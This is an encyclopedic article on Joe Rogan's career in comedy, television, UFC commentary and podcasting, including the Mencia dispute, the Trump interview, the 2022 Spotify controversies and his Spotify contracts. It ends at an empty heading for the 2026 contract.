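# Joe Rogan: comedian, UFC commentator and host of The Joe Rogan Experience

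## Stand-up comedy, television and UFC commentary

Joe Rogan (born 1967) is an American comedian, former sitcom actor and game-show host, and commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC). The UFC is the largest promoter of mixed martial arts, a combat sport that combines striking and grappling. Since December 2009 Rogan has also hosted The Joe Rogan Experience, a long, unscripted interview podcast that is one of the most popular in the world. He and his guests regularly discuss AI, so his background and how he gained his audience are relevant to anyone studying public opinion on AI.

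### Stand-up

Rogan competed in taekwondo before he became a comedian. In 1987 he won the lightweight title at the US Open and, according to *Uncompromising Positions*, a profile in The Pitch from his game-show years, the grand championship across all weight classes. He did impressions of his teammates on the way to tournaments, and two friends, Steve Graham and Ed Shorter, told him to try an open-mic night. He told a UFC interviewer in 2006 that he had doubted the idea because his friends found him funny but he expected strangers to just find him rude. He began to think he might be able to do comedy after seeing the comic Sam Kinison, whose act broke with the bland observational style of the 1980s.

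He did his first set on August 27, 1988, at Stitches, a Boston club, after six months of preparation. It lasted five minutes. Ten friends sat in the audience, and Rogan, who had fought in plenty of tournaments, almost backed out from fright. StageTime Magazine's *Comic Reflections* quotes the blog post he wrote about it twenty years later: he wore "a goofy blazer on with rolled up sleeves", the material was bad, and he left convinced that he had found his calling. (In the UFC interview he picks out that same blazer as the uniform of the dull comics whom Kinison swept aside.)

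About a year later, he got his first paid job, opening for Lenny Clarke, a star of the Boston scene, at a nightclub in Pittsfield, in western Massachusetts. Rogan wrote that a comic could make a decent living around Boston then, but only by driving a lot, often to bars and restaurants at the far end of the state. He also taught martial arts, delivered newspapers, drove a limousine and helped a private investigator. One night Jeff Sussman, a talent manager who would be involved in most of Rogan's later career, watched him try out a new five-minute routine and offered to represent him.

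Rogan moved to New York in 1990 and to Los Angeles in 1994. In Los Angeles, he performed on MTV's *Half-Hour Comedy Hour*, which led the network to offer him a three-year exclusive contract and $500 for the pilot of a game show. Rogan turned it down. Sussman sent tapes of Rogan's act to other networks, a bidding war followed, and Rogan signed a development deal with Disney, which retained him while it looked for a show to put him in. Around the same time, Mitzi Shore, who owned the Comedy Store in Hollywood, took him on as a regular. By his own account, he worked there without pay for the next 13 years and bought the club's new sound system.

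Rogan performs long routines rather than one-liners. He described one about the pyramids on StarTalk, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's show. Its premise is that stupid people outbred the clever ones until nobody was left who knew how anything worked. Rogan would tap the microphone, ask why it was loud, and tell the crowd he had no idea, even though his living depended on it.

### The quarrel with Carlos Mencia

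In 2005 Rogan used his blog to accuse Carlos Mencia of stealing other comedians' jokes. Mencia soon became much better known through his Comedy Central series, *Mind of Mencia*. On a Saturday night in February 2007 the two argued on stage at the Comedy Store. Accounts agree that Rogan made the first remark but differ on the circumstances. In *The Vigilantes of Comedy*, from the University of Virginia School of Law, Rogan spots Mencia in the audience and loses his temper. In Rogan's own account, which LAist reprinted that week in *Joe Rogan Banned From The Comedy Store*, he had finished his set and was introducing Kirk Fox, a comic who opened for Mencia on the road, when he called Mencia "Menstealia". Mencia, who was in the room, took the microphone from Fox and dared Rogan to say it to his face. A lawyer's blog post, Schwimmer Legal's *Accused plagiarist uses DMCA to remove video accusing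 him of plagiarism*, first said that Rogan had turned up at Mencia's act, then added a reader's correction that matches Rogan's order of events.

The argument that followed was loud and mostly profane. In the part that BackStory's *Segment from Patent Pending* transcribes, Rogan accuses Mencia of stealing material "constantly", and Mencia keeps asking which material. Mencia denied the charge. Rogan later said that the club's comics already had a warning system in which someone flashed a light when Mencia came in, so that whoever was on stage would hold back their best jokes.

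The confrontation had quick consequences for Rogan, which he described to Layser in *Joe Rogan*, a 2007 TV Guide interview. His agency, Gersh, which also represented Mencia, called and told him to apologize or leave, then dropped him when he refused. The Comedy Store banned him after Mencia told the management that he felt physically threatened. Rogan called the claim absurd, since in the video it is Mencia who hurls the insult. Within the week he had booked dates at the Improv on Melrose Avenue. He made light of the episode at the time ("I got another agent in five minutes"), but he was more serious years later in a documentary about the club, which BroBible's *Joe Rogan And Other Comedians Reflect On Carlos Mencia As Joke-Stealer* describes. He said there that if someone with a hit television show could lose his agent and his stage, it was no wonder that other comics kept quiet.

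Brian Redban, the friend who would later co-host the podcast, filmed the clash. Rogan combined the footage with clips of Mencia telling jokes and of other comedians telling similar ones earlier, then posted the video online. Mencia had YouTube remove it under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets a copyright owner demand removal, but copies stayed up on Rogan's own site and on Google Video. By December 2008 the video had more than two million views, according to the University of Virginia (2008), where it had helped prompt two law professors to study how comedians deal with joke theft. Suing over a joke is expensive, and it is often unclear which parts of a joke copyright protects. *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, by Oliar and Sprigman, examines the informal norms that comedians use instead of the courts, and the Comedy Store fight is one of the most public examples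 of comedians enforcing them.

In a 2021 New York Times profile of Rogan, summarized in TheWrap's *Joe Rogan, a Cancel Culture Critic, Called Out by Carlos Mencia*, Mencia said he found it ironic that a man who now objects to canceling anyone "started the building of his podcast by canceling me". That credits one video with a lot. Still, Rogan learned from the episode that he could reach a very large audience from his own website without a club, agent or network, and he would use that lesson again.

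### Specials and the Comedy Mothership

Rogan's first album, *I'm Gonna Be Dead Someday...*, came out in 2000. Houston Press says he recorded it at the Laff Stop in Houston, while other accounts say it was recorded over two shows at the Comedy Connection in Boston in December 1999. A Showtime special, *Joe Rogan: Live*, and the album *Shiny Happy Jihad* followed in 2007, within months of the Mencia fight. The album's timing was awkward because Comedy Central's record label released it and Comedy Central also broadcast Mencia's show. Rogan told Layser that his publicist wanted him to drop the subject.

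In 2012 he sold *Live from the Tabernacle* as a $5 download from his website, copying an experiment by the comedian Louis C.K. Netflix carried his later specials, *Triggered* (2016), *Strange Times* (2018) and *Burn the Boats*, which it streamed live from San Antonio, Texas, in August 2024.

In 2022 Rogan bought the Ritz, an old theater in downtown Austin, Texas, and in March 2023 he reopened it as the Comedy Mothership, a club with several rooms for stand-up. Bozzi (2026) criticizes the "Roganisation" of the Austin comedy scene, which Bozzi says has happened largely through *Kill Tony*, a podcast by the comedian Tony Hinchcliffe. Bozzi argues that a creed of offending everyone equally has helped to turn comedy into politics and politics into comedy.

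### NewsRadio

The Disney deal led first to *Hardball*, a 1994 Fox sitcom about a baseball team, in which Rogan played a conceited young star. Nobody had checked whether he could act until the president of Disney's television arm asked him, and Rogan answered that anyone who can lie can act. The series lasted nine episodes.

*NewsRadio*, which ran on NBC from 1995 to 1999, did much better. Rogan played Joe Garrelli, the electrician and handyman at a radio station. The part had first gone to Ray Romano, but the producers let him go after one rehearsal and brought in Rogan, who worked with the writers to reshape the character before the series began. According to Hollywood in Toto, they gave Garrelli a taste for conspiracy theories, but Rogan never became the breakout star. Phil Hartman, who played a newsreader, drew most of the attention.

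Rogan's view of the job improved over time. He called Garrelli a "very dumbed-down, censored version" of himself, said he had grown tired of playing the same man every week, and admitted he did it for the money. He later called it "a dream gig" because the work was easy, paid well, and left his evenings free for stand-up. The role also made him well known enough that Warner Bros. Records signed him for three albums in 1999 and Fox started planning a sitcom around him. He was to play a second-string sportscaster who becomes the token man on a women's talk show.

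### Fear Factor

That sitcom stalled in 2001, when NBC asked Rogan to host *Fear Factor*. He declined at first because he did not believe the network would ever air the show. Sussman persuaded him to accept, and Rogan later said he did it mainly to collect stories for his act. Contestants competed for prize money in tests of nerve. RealClearPolicy's *Joe Rogan and the Risk of Being Unreasonable* (2022) describes them lying covered in live insects or sitting trapped in a car as it dropped into deep water. Rogan had to explain each stunt and persuade contestants to go through with it.

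The program ran for six seasons, until 2006, and made him far better known than *NewsRadio* had. More people bought tickets to his stand-up shows, but some didn't expect an act that was filthy, included arguments about existence, and was nothing like his weekly appearances on NBC. Rogan told the UFC's interviewer that he could either tone the act down for these people, which would do nobody any good, or carry on and let them work it out. He carried on, and according to The Pitch, NBC never asked him to do otherwise. He told Layser that people kept coming up to him after shows to say they had had no idea he was funny.

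In the same interview, Rogan called *Fear Factor* a great job with good colleagues but also a stupid show, which he had mocked on stage while he was still hosting it. He and the comedian Doug Stanhope also took over Comedy Central's *The Man Show* in 2003, but that job ended the next year after arguments with the network over what they could say and show. When *Fear Factor* finished, he used some of his television money to hire two people full-time to film him and his friends on tour, and posted the clips on his site. The podcast followed in 2009. He returned for a last season of *Fear Factor* in 2011 and 2012, saying he "would hate to see somebody else do it", and hosted a short Syfy series in 2013.

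### The UFC

Rogan's work for the UFC began before *Fear Factor* and has outlasted it. He had become interested in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a style of grappling, after watching Royce Gracie win with it at UFC 2 in 1994. Sussman was a friend of Campbell McLaren, one of the UFC's creators, and through him Rogan became the promotion's backstage and post-fight interviewer, starting at UFC 12 in Dothan, Alabama, on February 7, 1997. He remembered 10,000-seat arenas in the middle of nowhere with perhaps 2,000 people in them. He quit after two years because the pay did not cover his travel.

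Zuffa bought the UFC in 2001. Rogan went to some events as a guest and talked at length about the fights with the new president, Dana White, who asked whether he had thought of commentating. Rogan said he just wanted to watch, but White asked him to do it once as a favor. He made his debut as a color commentator at UFC 37.5 in Las Vegas on June 22, 2002. He left again for *Fear Factor*, came back at UFC 40, and "wound up doing all of them". For about the first 15 events he took no fee, only good seats for himself and his friends.

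A broadcast normally pairs a play-by-play announcer, who describes the action, with a color commentator, who explains it. Explanation matters a great deal in mixed martial arts because much of a fight can take place on the floor, where a newcomer cannot tell which fighter is in trouble. The UFC's own interviewer admitted that Rogan had helped him out more than once when he didn't recognize a submission, a hold that forces an opponent to give up.

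Rogan also assesses the fighters as he commentates. In a clip that WNYC Studios' *Joe Rogan* plays, he tells viewers that "Tito does have a good jaw" and immediately mentions a tremendous blow the fighter had taken. He is almost certainly referring to Tito Ortiz, a former light heavyweight champion. A good jaw is the ability to take a hit to the head and stay conscious, so the remark helps viewers judge whether a punch is likely to end the fight, which is harder to see than whether it landed.

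Early critics complained that he did not sound like a sports broadcaster, and he agreed. He said he did no formal preparation beyond watching every fight, which he would have done anyway. Fans seem to have liked that. The RealClearPolicy essayist, who used to pool money with friends to buy the UFC's pay-per-view events, remembers that they thought more highly of Rogan's commentary than of *Fear Factor*. The World MMA Awards named him personality of the year four times. The sport also grew quickly while he was commentating, which he credited to *The Ultimate Fighter*, a reality series on the cable channel Spike. He told Layser that Zuffa had been down $44 million before the UFC got onto television.

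Rogan worked beside the play-by-play announcer Mike Goldberg until the end of 2016. His usual partners now are Jon Anik, the lead announcer, and Daniel Cormier, a former champion who shares the color commentary. He also works much less than he used to. Bloody Elbow (2025) reported that by the fall of 2025 he was calling only the UFC's main numbered events in the United States, not its smaller Fight Nights, which left him with no events in September and one in October. HITC's *Joe Rogan returns to UFC 326* (2026) described the same arrangement in March 2026, after he had sat out UFC 325 in Australia.

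The rule has at least one exception. The UFC put Rogan on the team for Freedom 250, an unnumbered event at the White House on June 14, 2026, although he had earlier voiced concern about holding fights there (Reality Tea, *Joe Rogan Lands Role at UFC Freedom 250 Event at White House*, 2026). In August the UFC assigned him to UFC 330 in Philadelphia, again with Anik and Cormier (Jeremy, *UFC 330 commentary team confirmed including Joe Rogan at the desk*, 2026).

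## How the podcast began and how its interviews work

### From tour videos to a live show

The Joe Rogan Experience began partly as a way to avoid editing. Redban was working in a computer store in Ohio and making videos for Doug Stanhope when Rogan hired him to film his stand-up tours. Fans wanted more clips, and sooner, but each one took a long time to edit. Live video needed no editing, so Redban began streaming on Justin.tv, a site where anyone could broadcast, from the green rooms of the clubs where Rogan performed. Rogan then suggested they do the same from his house, talk to fans in a chatroom and on Twitter, and release the audio afterwards as a podcast.

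Rogan and Redban went live on Ustream on December 24, 2009. Nobody spoke for much of the first episode because the two men were still working out the equipment. Animated snowflakes drifted across the picture. About a year later, in Dread Central's *The Final Chapter of our Chat with Joe Rogan*, Rogan described the start as the two of them "sitting in front of laptops bullshitting". Listeners complained about the sound, so over that first year the pair got professional microphones, a mixer and a soundboard, which Redban taught himself to run. Ari Shaffir, another comedian, became the first guest in January 2010, on episode 3. By August the show had its present name, a reference to the Jimi Hendrix Experience.

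Rogan has given more than one account of where the idea for the podcast came from. According to EssentiallySports, he traces it to 2007, when he appeared on the comedian Tom Green's web show and they discussed how such a show could make money. He also liked the loose talk on the radio show *Opie and Anthony* and the live stream that one of its hosts ran from a basement. But he told Dread Central that the podcast was "totally organic" and that he had never sat down and decided to make his own radio show. He may well have had the idea for years and still started without a plan.

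### How it became a business

Rogan credited the show's early growth to a regular schedule. The podcast began weekly and soon went to two episodes a week. TheTVDB, an online database of series, lists 65 episodes for 2010, 104 for 2011 and 133 for 2012.

The podcast's first sponsor, in May 2010, was Fleshlight, a maker of sex toys. Rogan's management was uneasy about it, but he said his Twitter followers had voted unanimously to accept. That summer he complained on the show about the server that stored his episodes. Rob Walch, who worked for the podcast hosting company Libsyn, was listening and sent an email. Walch recalled in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *How a Pittsburgh company helped make Joe Rogan the king* (2021) that Rogan phoned fifteen minutes later and explained that he handled all this himself because "I'm a nerd."

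Keystone Edge's *Joe Rogan selects Pittsburgh podcasters for online distribution* (2010) reported in August that the show had outgrown its old host's data transfer limit. The new deal, with Libsyn's owner, Wizzard Media, included an iPhone app that mapped listeners' locations. Walch pointed out that a touring comedian could use the map to decide where to book shows, so the podcast could help sell tickets even before it earned much from advertising.

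Libsyn also brought in Rogan's first mainstream advertisers, the phone company Ting and the audiobook seller Audible. Walch recalled persuading Rogan to drop an earlier sponsor's product to attract such companies. The product was presumably Fleshlight's, but Rogan tweeted in July 2012 that the company had dropped him, saying it had saturated his market. Rogan's tweet is probably more reliable, since Walch was recalling events from about a decade earlier.

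In May 2011 the satellite radio company SiriusXM began carrying the show on an uncensored talk channel. Rogan had doubted that this would add many listeners, because the podcast was already getting "hundreds of thousands of downloads every week". In January 2013 he and Redban started putting full video episodes on YouTube.

Jamie Vernon, now the producer, arrived at about the same time. Some accounts date the hiring to 2012 and others to late 2013, but Vernon's own recollections point to the end of 2012. Vernon has said that he flew from Ohio to Los Angeles on a one-way ticket in September 2012. On episode 2073, in December 2023, Rogan guessed that they had worked together for nine years. EssentiallySports reported that Vernon corrected him, saying it was eleven years, starting around episode 300. TheTVDB's yearly counts add up to 304 episodes by the end of 2012, which puts episode 300 in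 the last days of December. The later hiring date seems to come from the gradual handover that followed. Vernon started as Redban's assistant, shared the work during 2013 as Redban cut back, and then took over completely.

Rogan hired Vernon, an audio engineer, on instinct. They met at the Ice House, a comedy club in Pasadena, where Vernon told him the podcast had sound problems and offered to take a look. Rogan admitted on the same episode that he had known nothing about Vernon and that Vernon could have been a con artist.

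### What happens in an episode

Walch recalls that early episodes ran for about an hour. Most now last two or three hours, and a few last more than five. By 2013, Redban found that Rogan sometimes wanted to continue for six or seven hours, which was one reason the show needed a second producer. By November 2026 there were more than 2,500 episodes. Most are conversations with one guest, but Rogan also makes a separate series about mixed martial arts and live "Fight Companion" episodes in which he and his friends watch the UFC.

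Rogan does not script his interviews. He told Dread Central that other people's podcasts disappointed him because he could hear the host moving on to the next prepared question. He first said he did not prepare at all, then corrected himself, saying he knows who his guests are and what he would like to ask them about, but does not bring "a sheet of paper with thirty questions". He chooses guests who interest him. A year into the show, people were already emailing every day to promote their books, and someone from Vegan.com wanted to come on and debate him about eating animals.

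Many of Rogan's subjects came from his fans. In 1998, he and the friends he played the video game *Quake* with set up a message board on his website. It grew to millions of posts about religion, philosophy, psychedelic drugs and physics, along with much obscene material. Rogan called it his main source of news. He told StarTalk in 2013 that its members posted whole articles, and that as a comedian he had no boss and plenty of free time, so he could look into whatever caught his attention.

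Vernon looks things up while the others talk and puts them on a screen. In PC Gamer's *The Joe Rogan Experience's Young Jamie talks PUBG and competitive streaming*, he gave a typical example: when the musician Reggie Watts was describing the video game *Borderlands 2*, Vernon found a live stream of it and left it running for Rogan to watch. Rogan has said that Vernon does the work of three people and that the two of them are "kind of telepathic". Vernon's searches help most when someone half remembers a news story or wants to show a picture. They are much less useful when a guest makes ten disputed claims in five minutes, because he would have to find a reliable source for each one while the conversation moved on.

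The format gives specialists time that broadcasters almost never offer. Neil deGrasse Tyson of StarTalk went on episode 310 without knowing there was no time limit. In the first hour, he and Rogan discussed planets made of diamond, asteroid mining, supervolcanoes and whether the Apollo moon landings really happened, which Rogan "grilled" him about at length. They then talked for another hour and a half. Andrew Yang, then a little-known presidential candidate, used a 2019 episode to explain universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every adult. His campaign averaged 62 donations a day in the month before the interview and about 2,150 a day in the month after.

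Tyson knew enough to answer questions about Apollo, but when a guest makes doubtful claims, often nobody else in the room can test them. In June 2019 Rogan interviewed Bob Lazar, who says he worked on alien spacecraft at a secret site near Area 51, a US military base in Nevada. The other guest, Jeremy Corbell, had made a documentary about Lazar. The episode became the most watched on the show's YouTube channel, with more than 66 million views, and prompted an internet joke about storming the base. The same inability to test guests' claims mattered far more in the later dispute over COVID-19.

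Rogan has argued that an interview's length is a kind of test. He told Tyson that nobody can hide anything over so many hours, because "it eventually comes out". A long conversation may reveal a guest's temperament, and whether they understand a subject or have only memorized some lines. It is less likely to expose factual errors, because listeners who don't already know the answer may not notice when a confident speaker is wrong, even over three hours.

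### Donald Trump on episode 2219

Rogan had earlier refused to have Trump on the show, saying he was "not interested in helping him", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s Joe Rogan Experience interview draws over 28 million views* (2024). In 2020 he said he would probably vote for Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. Gardner's *Joe Rogan says Kamala Harris is ‘nailing it’ against Trump* (2024) reported that he was praising Harris, Trump's opponent, as late as September 2024. But on October 25, eleven days before the election, he released a nearly three-hour interview with Trump.

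Rogan's episode with Donald Trump had more than 750,000 YouTube views in its first hour and 10 million in twelve, according to NOTUS's *Trump Brought a Meandering ‘Weave’ to a Three-Hour Joe Rogan Experience* (2024). After a day it had 26 million, just short of the show's ten most watched episodes, which had between 27 million and 68 million each, according to Newsweek's *Joe Rogan's Donald Trump Episode Racks Up 26 Million Views* (2024). The 26 million excludes people who listened on Spotify or Apple.

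The video also set off a small dispute. The YouTube link disappeared on the Friday night. The Daily Dot's *YouTube accused of suppressing search for Trump’s Joe Rogan interview* quotes Rogan's statement that YouTube was not censoring anything and that his team had removed the link because of a fault in Spotify's upload system. The following week, some YouTube searches failed to show the full episode prominently. This time Rogan accused the company of hiding it on purpose and posted the whole interview on X. YouTube acknowledged the search problem and fixed it, but Rogan offered no evidence that anyone had caused it deliberately.

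In *Fact check*, CNN's fact-checker, Dale, counted at least 32 false claims by Trump in his interview with Rogan, and said the list was incomplete. The claims covered immigration, energy, crowd sizes, schools, Harris and the 2020 election, and reporters had debunked many of them months or years before. Rogan did not correct any of the 32, and on the election he "helped encourage some of these claims", according to ABC News' *Trump repeated election lies in his interview with Joe Rogan*. Poynter (2024) gave its lowest rating, Pants on Fire, to Trump's statement that he had won in 2020, when Joe Biden received 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232.

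Vernon could have put those two numbers on the screen in seconds, but they would not have ended the argument. Trump says Biden won by fraud, and answering that properly means going through court cases and recounts state by state. Trump had been making the claim for four years, so a reporter preparing for the interview would have had that material ready, but Rogan probably would not, given how he prepares.

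Harris never appeared on the show. Rogan turned down her campaign's conditions for an interview, one of which was that he travel to meet her. Botros (2024), in *Joe Rogan says a Kamala Harris interview isn’t off the table*, reported on October 30 that he said afterwards he was still open to it. The campaign blamed scheduling. An adviser to Harris's husband later mentioned another possible reason, that some progressive staff had objected to her going on the show. On November 4, the day before the election, Rogan endorsed Trump.

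### Conversation or journalism

Megyn Kelly, a former television news anchor who now hosts a talk show, thought the Trump episode was a success. Kelly (2024) argued in *‘Totally Brilliant’* that Rogan had delivered what he promised, a conversation rather than an interview. After three hours, she was impressed by Trump's energy, humor and quickness at 78, and saw no sign of the mental decline that some of his opponents alleged. A long conversation can show this sort of thing when a ten-minute interview full of interruptions probably would not.

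Rogan described the show the same way long before he had any politicians on it. "It's a conversation," he told Dread Central, adding that he was not attached to any of his ideas. He knew even then that some listeners took it more seriously. A nineteen-year-old from Ireland had told him that the podcast was making him reconsider his entire life. Rogan said he was glad to have this influence but felt no extra pressure, and that he had no more responsibility to his listeners than to himself. In 2021, after criticism of his remarks about vaccines, he said that he was not a doctor or "a respected source of information".

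It is fair to say in Rogan's defence that he has never called himself a reporter, and that a listener who wants Trump cross-examined can find that elsewhere. But this does not explain why he pressed Tyson so hard about the moon landings and Trump so little about the 2020 election. Rogan can question a guest, and does so when he doubts what he is hearing, so how closely he checks a claim depends heavily on what he already believes. The defence is also harder to accept in this case because he endorsed Trump ten days after their conversation.

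Rogan has not been a reliable ally of Trump since. He attended the inauguration in January 2025, but by that summer he was attacking the administration's handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he later criticized its tariffs, immigration raids and war with Iran. Backus (2026), in *Joe Rogan's podcast drops in rankings as he takes aim at Trump*, quotes him from November 2026 objecting that agents "snatch people out of their taco stand" after twenty years in the country. The two men stayed friendly through at least part of this period. In April 2026 Rogan stood behind Trump in the Oval Office as Trump signed an order to speed up research on psychedelic therapy and teased him for being a liberal.

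On December 1, 2026, Rogan called the immigration raids a "terrible idea" and warned that masked officers who don't have to identify themselves set a precedent any later government could use. He also said he had never voted Republican before Trump, and that the border was a major reason he had backed him. In the same episode, he claimed the Biden administration had brought in tens of thousands of criminals and moved them to swing states to "rig votes".

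## The Spotify contracts and the size of the audience

Until 2020, anyone could hear The Joe Rogan Experience in any podcast app or watch it on YouTube. Rogan then signed with Spotify, the Swedish music streaming company, and has since renewed twice. All three contracts are licensing deals, which let a platform distribute a show and sell its advertising while the maker keeps ownership. They differ most in exclusivity, which limits full episodes to one platform.

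| | 2020 contract | 2024 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 19, 2020 | February 2, 2024 | October 8, 2026 |
| Length | Three and a half years | "Multiyear"; renewed after two years and eight months | "Multiyear"; no end date published |
| Reported value | At first more than $100 million, later at least $200 million | Up to $250 million, a figure Spotify disputes | No official figure; reportedly similar terms to 2024 |
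| Full episodes | Only on Spotify from the end of 2020 | Spotify, YouTube, Apple and Amazon | Spotify and other platforms |
| Advertising sales | Spotify, with Rogan's existing agency | Spotify | Reportedly Spotify |

### The 2020 contract

Rogan explained the first contract in an Instagram post, reprinted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify inks multi-year exclusive deal for The Joe Rogan Experience podcast*. The show would reach Spotify on September 1 and stay on other platforms until the end of the year, when it would become exclusive to Spotify. It would still be free, and clips would still go up on YouTube. He stressed that Spotify "won't have any creative control over the show". The company promised the same, according to Podcaster News (2020).

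Nieman Lab (2020) pointed out that the exclusivity covered video as well as audio. Rogan was therefore giving up a large audience on YouTube, where full episodes typically drew well over a million views each. Ad Age's *Spotify inks exclusive deal with 'The Joe Rogan Experience' podcast* put the channel's total for March 2020 at more than 100 million streams. Nieman Lab heard that PMM, the agency that already sold Rogan's ads, would continue to do so, which is consistent with Ad Age's report that Spotify would begin selling them in September through a partnership with PMM.

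The value of the contract caused more confusion. On the day of the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported more than $100 million, "depending on performance metrics", while the journalist Yashar Ali said $200 million. Podnews' *Joe Rogan signs exclusive deal with Spotify* (2020) printed both numbers. Later coverage mostly repeated the lower one, usually without the words "more than". In February 2022, Marquardt (2022) still wrote in Fortune that Spotify had spent $100 million. Later that month, the New York Times reported that the deal had been worth at least $200 million from the start, with the possibility of more. The report relied on two anonymous people who knew the details, and *Spotify didn't pay $100m for the Joe Rogan podcast after all*, by Haslam, quotes the passage.

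So people came to treat $100 million as the price when it was a minimum. The total may also have been hard to state in advance because Rogan's pay from Spotify depended on audience targets, according to Quartz (2024), citing the Journal. Quartz gives an estimated payout of $180 million to $220 million.

Many fans disliked the move to Spotify. Rogan's YouTube announcement had 20,000 likes and 18,000 dislikes when Podnews went to press, and nearly all the comments were negative. Marco Arment, who makes the podcast app Overcast, predicted "massive audience loss". His prediction was reasonable, because Apple Podcasts and the apps that use its directory accounted for about 70% of all podcast plays at the time, while Spotify accounted for 9.1%. Investors were happier, and Spotify's shares rose 7.7% on the news and 19% within a few days, according to Jones (2024), in *Exclusive podcasts have lost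 their allure for Spotify chief Daniel Ek*.

### The COVID-19 and racial-slur disputes of 2022

On December 31, 2021, Rogan released an interview with Robert Malone, a doctor who has called himself the "inventor" of mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 shots in the United States. Malone argued on the show that a "mass formation psychosis" had led much of the public to believe what officials told them about the pandemic. Two weeks later, 270 scientists and medical professionals said in an open letter to Spotify that the episode promoted "baseless conspiracy theories" (Ceron, 2022, *Spotify Pressured by 270 Scientists, Medical Professionals Over Joe Rogan Episode*).

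The letter's signatories described themselves as "doctors, nurses, scientists, and educators", though accounts often shorten this to "270 doctors". They demanded "a clear and public policy to moderate misinformation", as quoted by TheWrap, but did not ask Spotify to drop Rogan. After reportedly reading the letter, the musician Neil Young told his managers and record label, "They can have Rogan or Young. Not both", and said he wanted all his music off the service.

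Spotify kept Rogan and took down Young's songs. Joni Mitchell and several other musicians also left the platform. Spotify changed its policies and added content advisories, which was at least part of what the signatories had asked for, but it kept the Malone episode up.

The second dispute began within days. The singer India Arie, who had already pulled her music over Rogan's "language around race", shared a compilation of him saying the N-word on old episodes. Loudwire counts 24 instances. Rogan apologized on Instagram on February 5. He said the video took the clips out of context, but admitted they looked terrible and hoped the controversy could be "a teachable moment". Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, condemned the language but added, "I do not believe that silencing Joe is the answer" (Fortune, 2024).

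Spotify then removed dozens of old episodes. According to Silicon Republic's *Spotify removes 113 Joe Rogan podcast episodes amid racial slur controversy* (2022), the company said it did so at Rogan's own request. Loudwire found that the episodes all dated from before 2019 and featured guests such as the comedians Bill Burr and Tom Segura, so they had nothing to do with COVID-19. Headlines such as the Free Speech Project's *Spotify pulls more than 110 episodes of ‘The Joe Rogan Experience’ podcast* (2022), which places the removals "amid COVID-19 misinformation controversy", can give the false impression that the episodes were about the pandemic.

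The figure of 113 is also too high for the number of episodes removed over the racial-slur dispute. It comes from JRE Missing, a website that tracks episodes missing from Spotify, and it covers everything missing since the show moved there. The Quint's *Spotify Removes Episodes of Joe Rogan's Podcast; Joe Apologises for Racial Slur* reports that 71 of the site's entries disappeared in February 2022. Those entries represent 70 episodes, because one was in two parts. The other 42 entries were missing before the dispute began.

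The usual explanation for those 42 is that Spotify never carried them when it took over the back catalog in 2020. TheBlaze instead says that Spotify deleted roughly 40 episodes the previous April. Perhaps someone noticed the gaps that April and later writers mistook this for the date of a deletion. Either way, Rogan's apology can account for only about 70 of the 113.

The two disputes exposed a conflict in the 2020 contract. It gave Rogan creative control, so Spotify could say it was a platform that left its creators alone. But Spotify had also paid heavily for exclusive rights to the show, so critics treated it like a publisher. Carman (2022), in *Spotify is more confused about Joe Rogan than ever*, observed that the company claimed to treat all creators alike one day and admitted to private discussions with Rogan and pulled episodes the next. Critics of an ordinary podcast have no single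 company to complain to, because it is available in dozens of apps.

The boycott did little commercial damage. TechCrunch reported that neither the departures nor the bad press affected Spotify's number of paying subscribers at the time, and that rival services gained nothing. Young stayed away for about two years, although The A.V. Club's *Spotify wants more of what Joe Rogan is peddling* says he left only "briefly". He returned in March 2024 because Apple and Amazon had begun to carry Rogan's show too, and he could not leave every service that did.

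### Why Spotify gave up exclusivity

By then Spotify had signed Rogan again, on February 2, 2024, and ended the exclusivity. According to Axios' *Spotify signs new multiyear podcast deal with Joe Rogan* (2024), Spotify sells the ads and distributes the show to Apple, Amazon and YouTube as well as on its own service. Some descriptions of this contract, including Axios's, still call it "exclusive", but the word refers to Spotify's role as the distributor.

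Ek gave his reasons to investors the following week. He said exclusive shows had been a "net positive" but had not helped the business as much as Spotify expected. Exclusivity made sense for a small company trying to grow, he said, but Spotify was by then the biggest podcast player in many markets. Podcasters also disliked exclusivity because they want as many people as possible to hear them.

Rogan's show was free to every Spotify user, so it could attract people to the app without making them pay. Many people had assumed Spotify was copying Netflix, which spent billions on exclusive programs, but those programs bring in subscribers. Spotify had to earn most of its money from the show through advertising, and ad prices depend partly on audience size. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jones that Spotify had limited what it could earn from the ads by forcing people to use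 its own app.

The company also needed to cut costs. It had made a profit in only one quarter in the previous two years and had lost $575.7 million in 2023. In December 2023 it laid off about 1,500 people, or 17% of its staff. It had already parted with Barack and Michelle Obama and with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, whose podcast deals had cost $25 million and $20 million. In the weeks around Rogan's renewal, it also opened *Call Her Daddy*, Alex Cooper's comedy and relationships show, to other audio platforms. TechCrunch suggested that sharing Rogan with other companies could also reduce the criticism Spotify faced when he said something controversial.

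It is harder to tell how exclusivity affected Rogan's own audience. Tsai's *Joe Rogan No Longer Exclusive to Spotify* quotes a data investigation by The Verge, which found that Rogan's influence had waned while the show was exclusive. Appearances promoted guests less than before, and the news mentioned him far less often. Spotify told Podnews (*Joe Rogan renews; no exclusivity*, 2024) that his guests, many of them podcasters, saw engagement with their own shows rise by an average of 47% after an appearance. These findings are compatible, because an appearance could still help a guest a great deal, but less than it had in 2019.

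Spotify also said podcast listening on its service had grown 232% since Rogan's show became exclusive, and that the show's revenue rose 45% in 2023. The 232% figure covers every podcast on Spotify, and the company was spending heavily on all of them in those years, so it is weak evidence of how much Rogan contributed.

The Journal estimated that the 2024 contract could be worth up to $250 million. The deal combined a minimum guarantee, which Spotify pays whatever the ads earn, with a share of the advertising revenue, so nobody could know its total value in advance. Spotify told TechCrunch and The Guardian that the Journal's figure was incorrect. It would not provide another and did not say whether the estimate was too high or too low.

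Ek said he wanted smaller guarantees and more revenue sharing, so that Spotify would lose less if a show flopped. The Journal's reporting suggests that Rogan, perhaps the podcaster least likely to flop, still got a guarantee. His percentage of the ad revenue is not public. In other deals, Spotify had kept half of the revenue from ads that hosts read themselves.

### The 2026 contract

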